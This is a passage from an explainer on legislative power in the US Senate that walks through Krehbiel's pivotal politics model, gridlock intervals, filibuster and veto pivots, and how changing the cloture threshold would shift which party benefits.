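The remedy is to apply the layered formula to each kind of bill separately and then average the results. This requires knowing what makes the bodies agree, and the voting rules do not contain that information.

### Power at a position on the political spectrum

*Pivotal Politics* (Krehbiel 1998) gives a different account of power, based on what legislators want. The vote that matters is the one that ends a filibuster or overrides a veto, not the one that completes a simple majority. In the model, legislators have positions on a left-right line and prefer policies closer to their own. According to lecture slides from the University of Georgia, the median legislator first proposes a bill, the *filibuster pivot* then decides whether it gets past a filibuster,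 and the president signs or vetoes it. If the president vetoes it, the *veto pivot* decides whether Congress overrides the veto.

For example, suppose the senators are numbered from 1 on the left to 100 on the right, and each senator's number is also their preferred position. Leaving out the House and the president for now, suppose the current law is at 65. The senators in the middle would like to move it to about 50, but they need 60 votes, so senator 60 must agree. Senator 60 is five steps from the current law and will accept nothing further left than 55, which is five steps away on the other side. The new law therefore ends up at 55, rather than at about 50 as it would with a simple majority.

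If the current law is at position 55, nothing can pass. Senators 60 to 100 oppose any move to the left, and senators 1 to 41 oppose any move to the right. Each group has 41 members, enough to block cloture. Any law between positions 41 and 60 is stuck in the same way, and this range is called the *gridlock interval*. If cloture required 67 votes, the interval would stretch from 34 to 67. Under simple majority rule, it almost disappears.

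A president can widen the interval. If the president is far to the right, a move to the left needs 67 votes to override a veto, so the interval runs from 41 to 67. Abolishing the filibuster would then make it easier to move laws to the right but not to the left.

In this account, a senator's power depends on their position on a left-right line, whereas under the Banzhaf index all senators have equal power. If every Democrat is to the left of every Republican, a majority of 53 Republicans needs senator 41, counting from the left, to move a law to the right. That senator is the seventh Democrat from the centre. From January 2027, 56 Democrats will need senator 60, the fourth Republican from the centre, to move a law to the left. A senator at either end of the line is never pivotal.

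Krehbiel argues that divided government has little effect on how much legislation Congress passes. Curry and Lee's figures partly support this. Majority parties failed on 43% of their priorities when they controlled both chambers and the presidency and on 51% when they did not, a difference that was not statistically significant. But they got most of what they wanted on 35% of priorities when they had full control and on only 15% when they did not. Party control therefore affected what the laws contained more than whether any law passed.

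### Changing the threshold

The coin-flip index is most useful to someone designing a rule for future members whose views are unknown. It shows that a higher Senate threshold raises senators' power relative to representatives'. It can't predict how many bills would pass or which party would benefit.

The two-bloc model does show which party would benefit from abolishing the filibuster, but the answer depends on who controls the House and the presidency. From January 2027, Democrats will control both chambers and a Republican will be president. If the parties are disciplined, a bill will need support from both whether the Senate requires 51 votes or 60, because the president could veto it. Abolition would therefore leave each party's index at 1/2. If one party controlled both chambers and the presidency, abolition would raise its index from 1/2 to 1. The model can't show how internal disagreements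 would limit the majority, or distinguish between thresholds of 60 and 67.

Krehbiel's model can predict which laws a new threshold would expose to change and how far they would move. It needs the positions of the senators and of current law, so it can't measure the power of a seat before anyone knows who will hold it. It also leaves out issues that don't fit on a left-to-right line.

None of the three approaches explains why a majority would keep a threshold it could abolish. LegBranch suggests that some members of the majority party defend the filibuster because they see a risk in becoming the median voter, whose vote would then decide the outcome.
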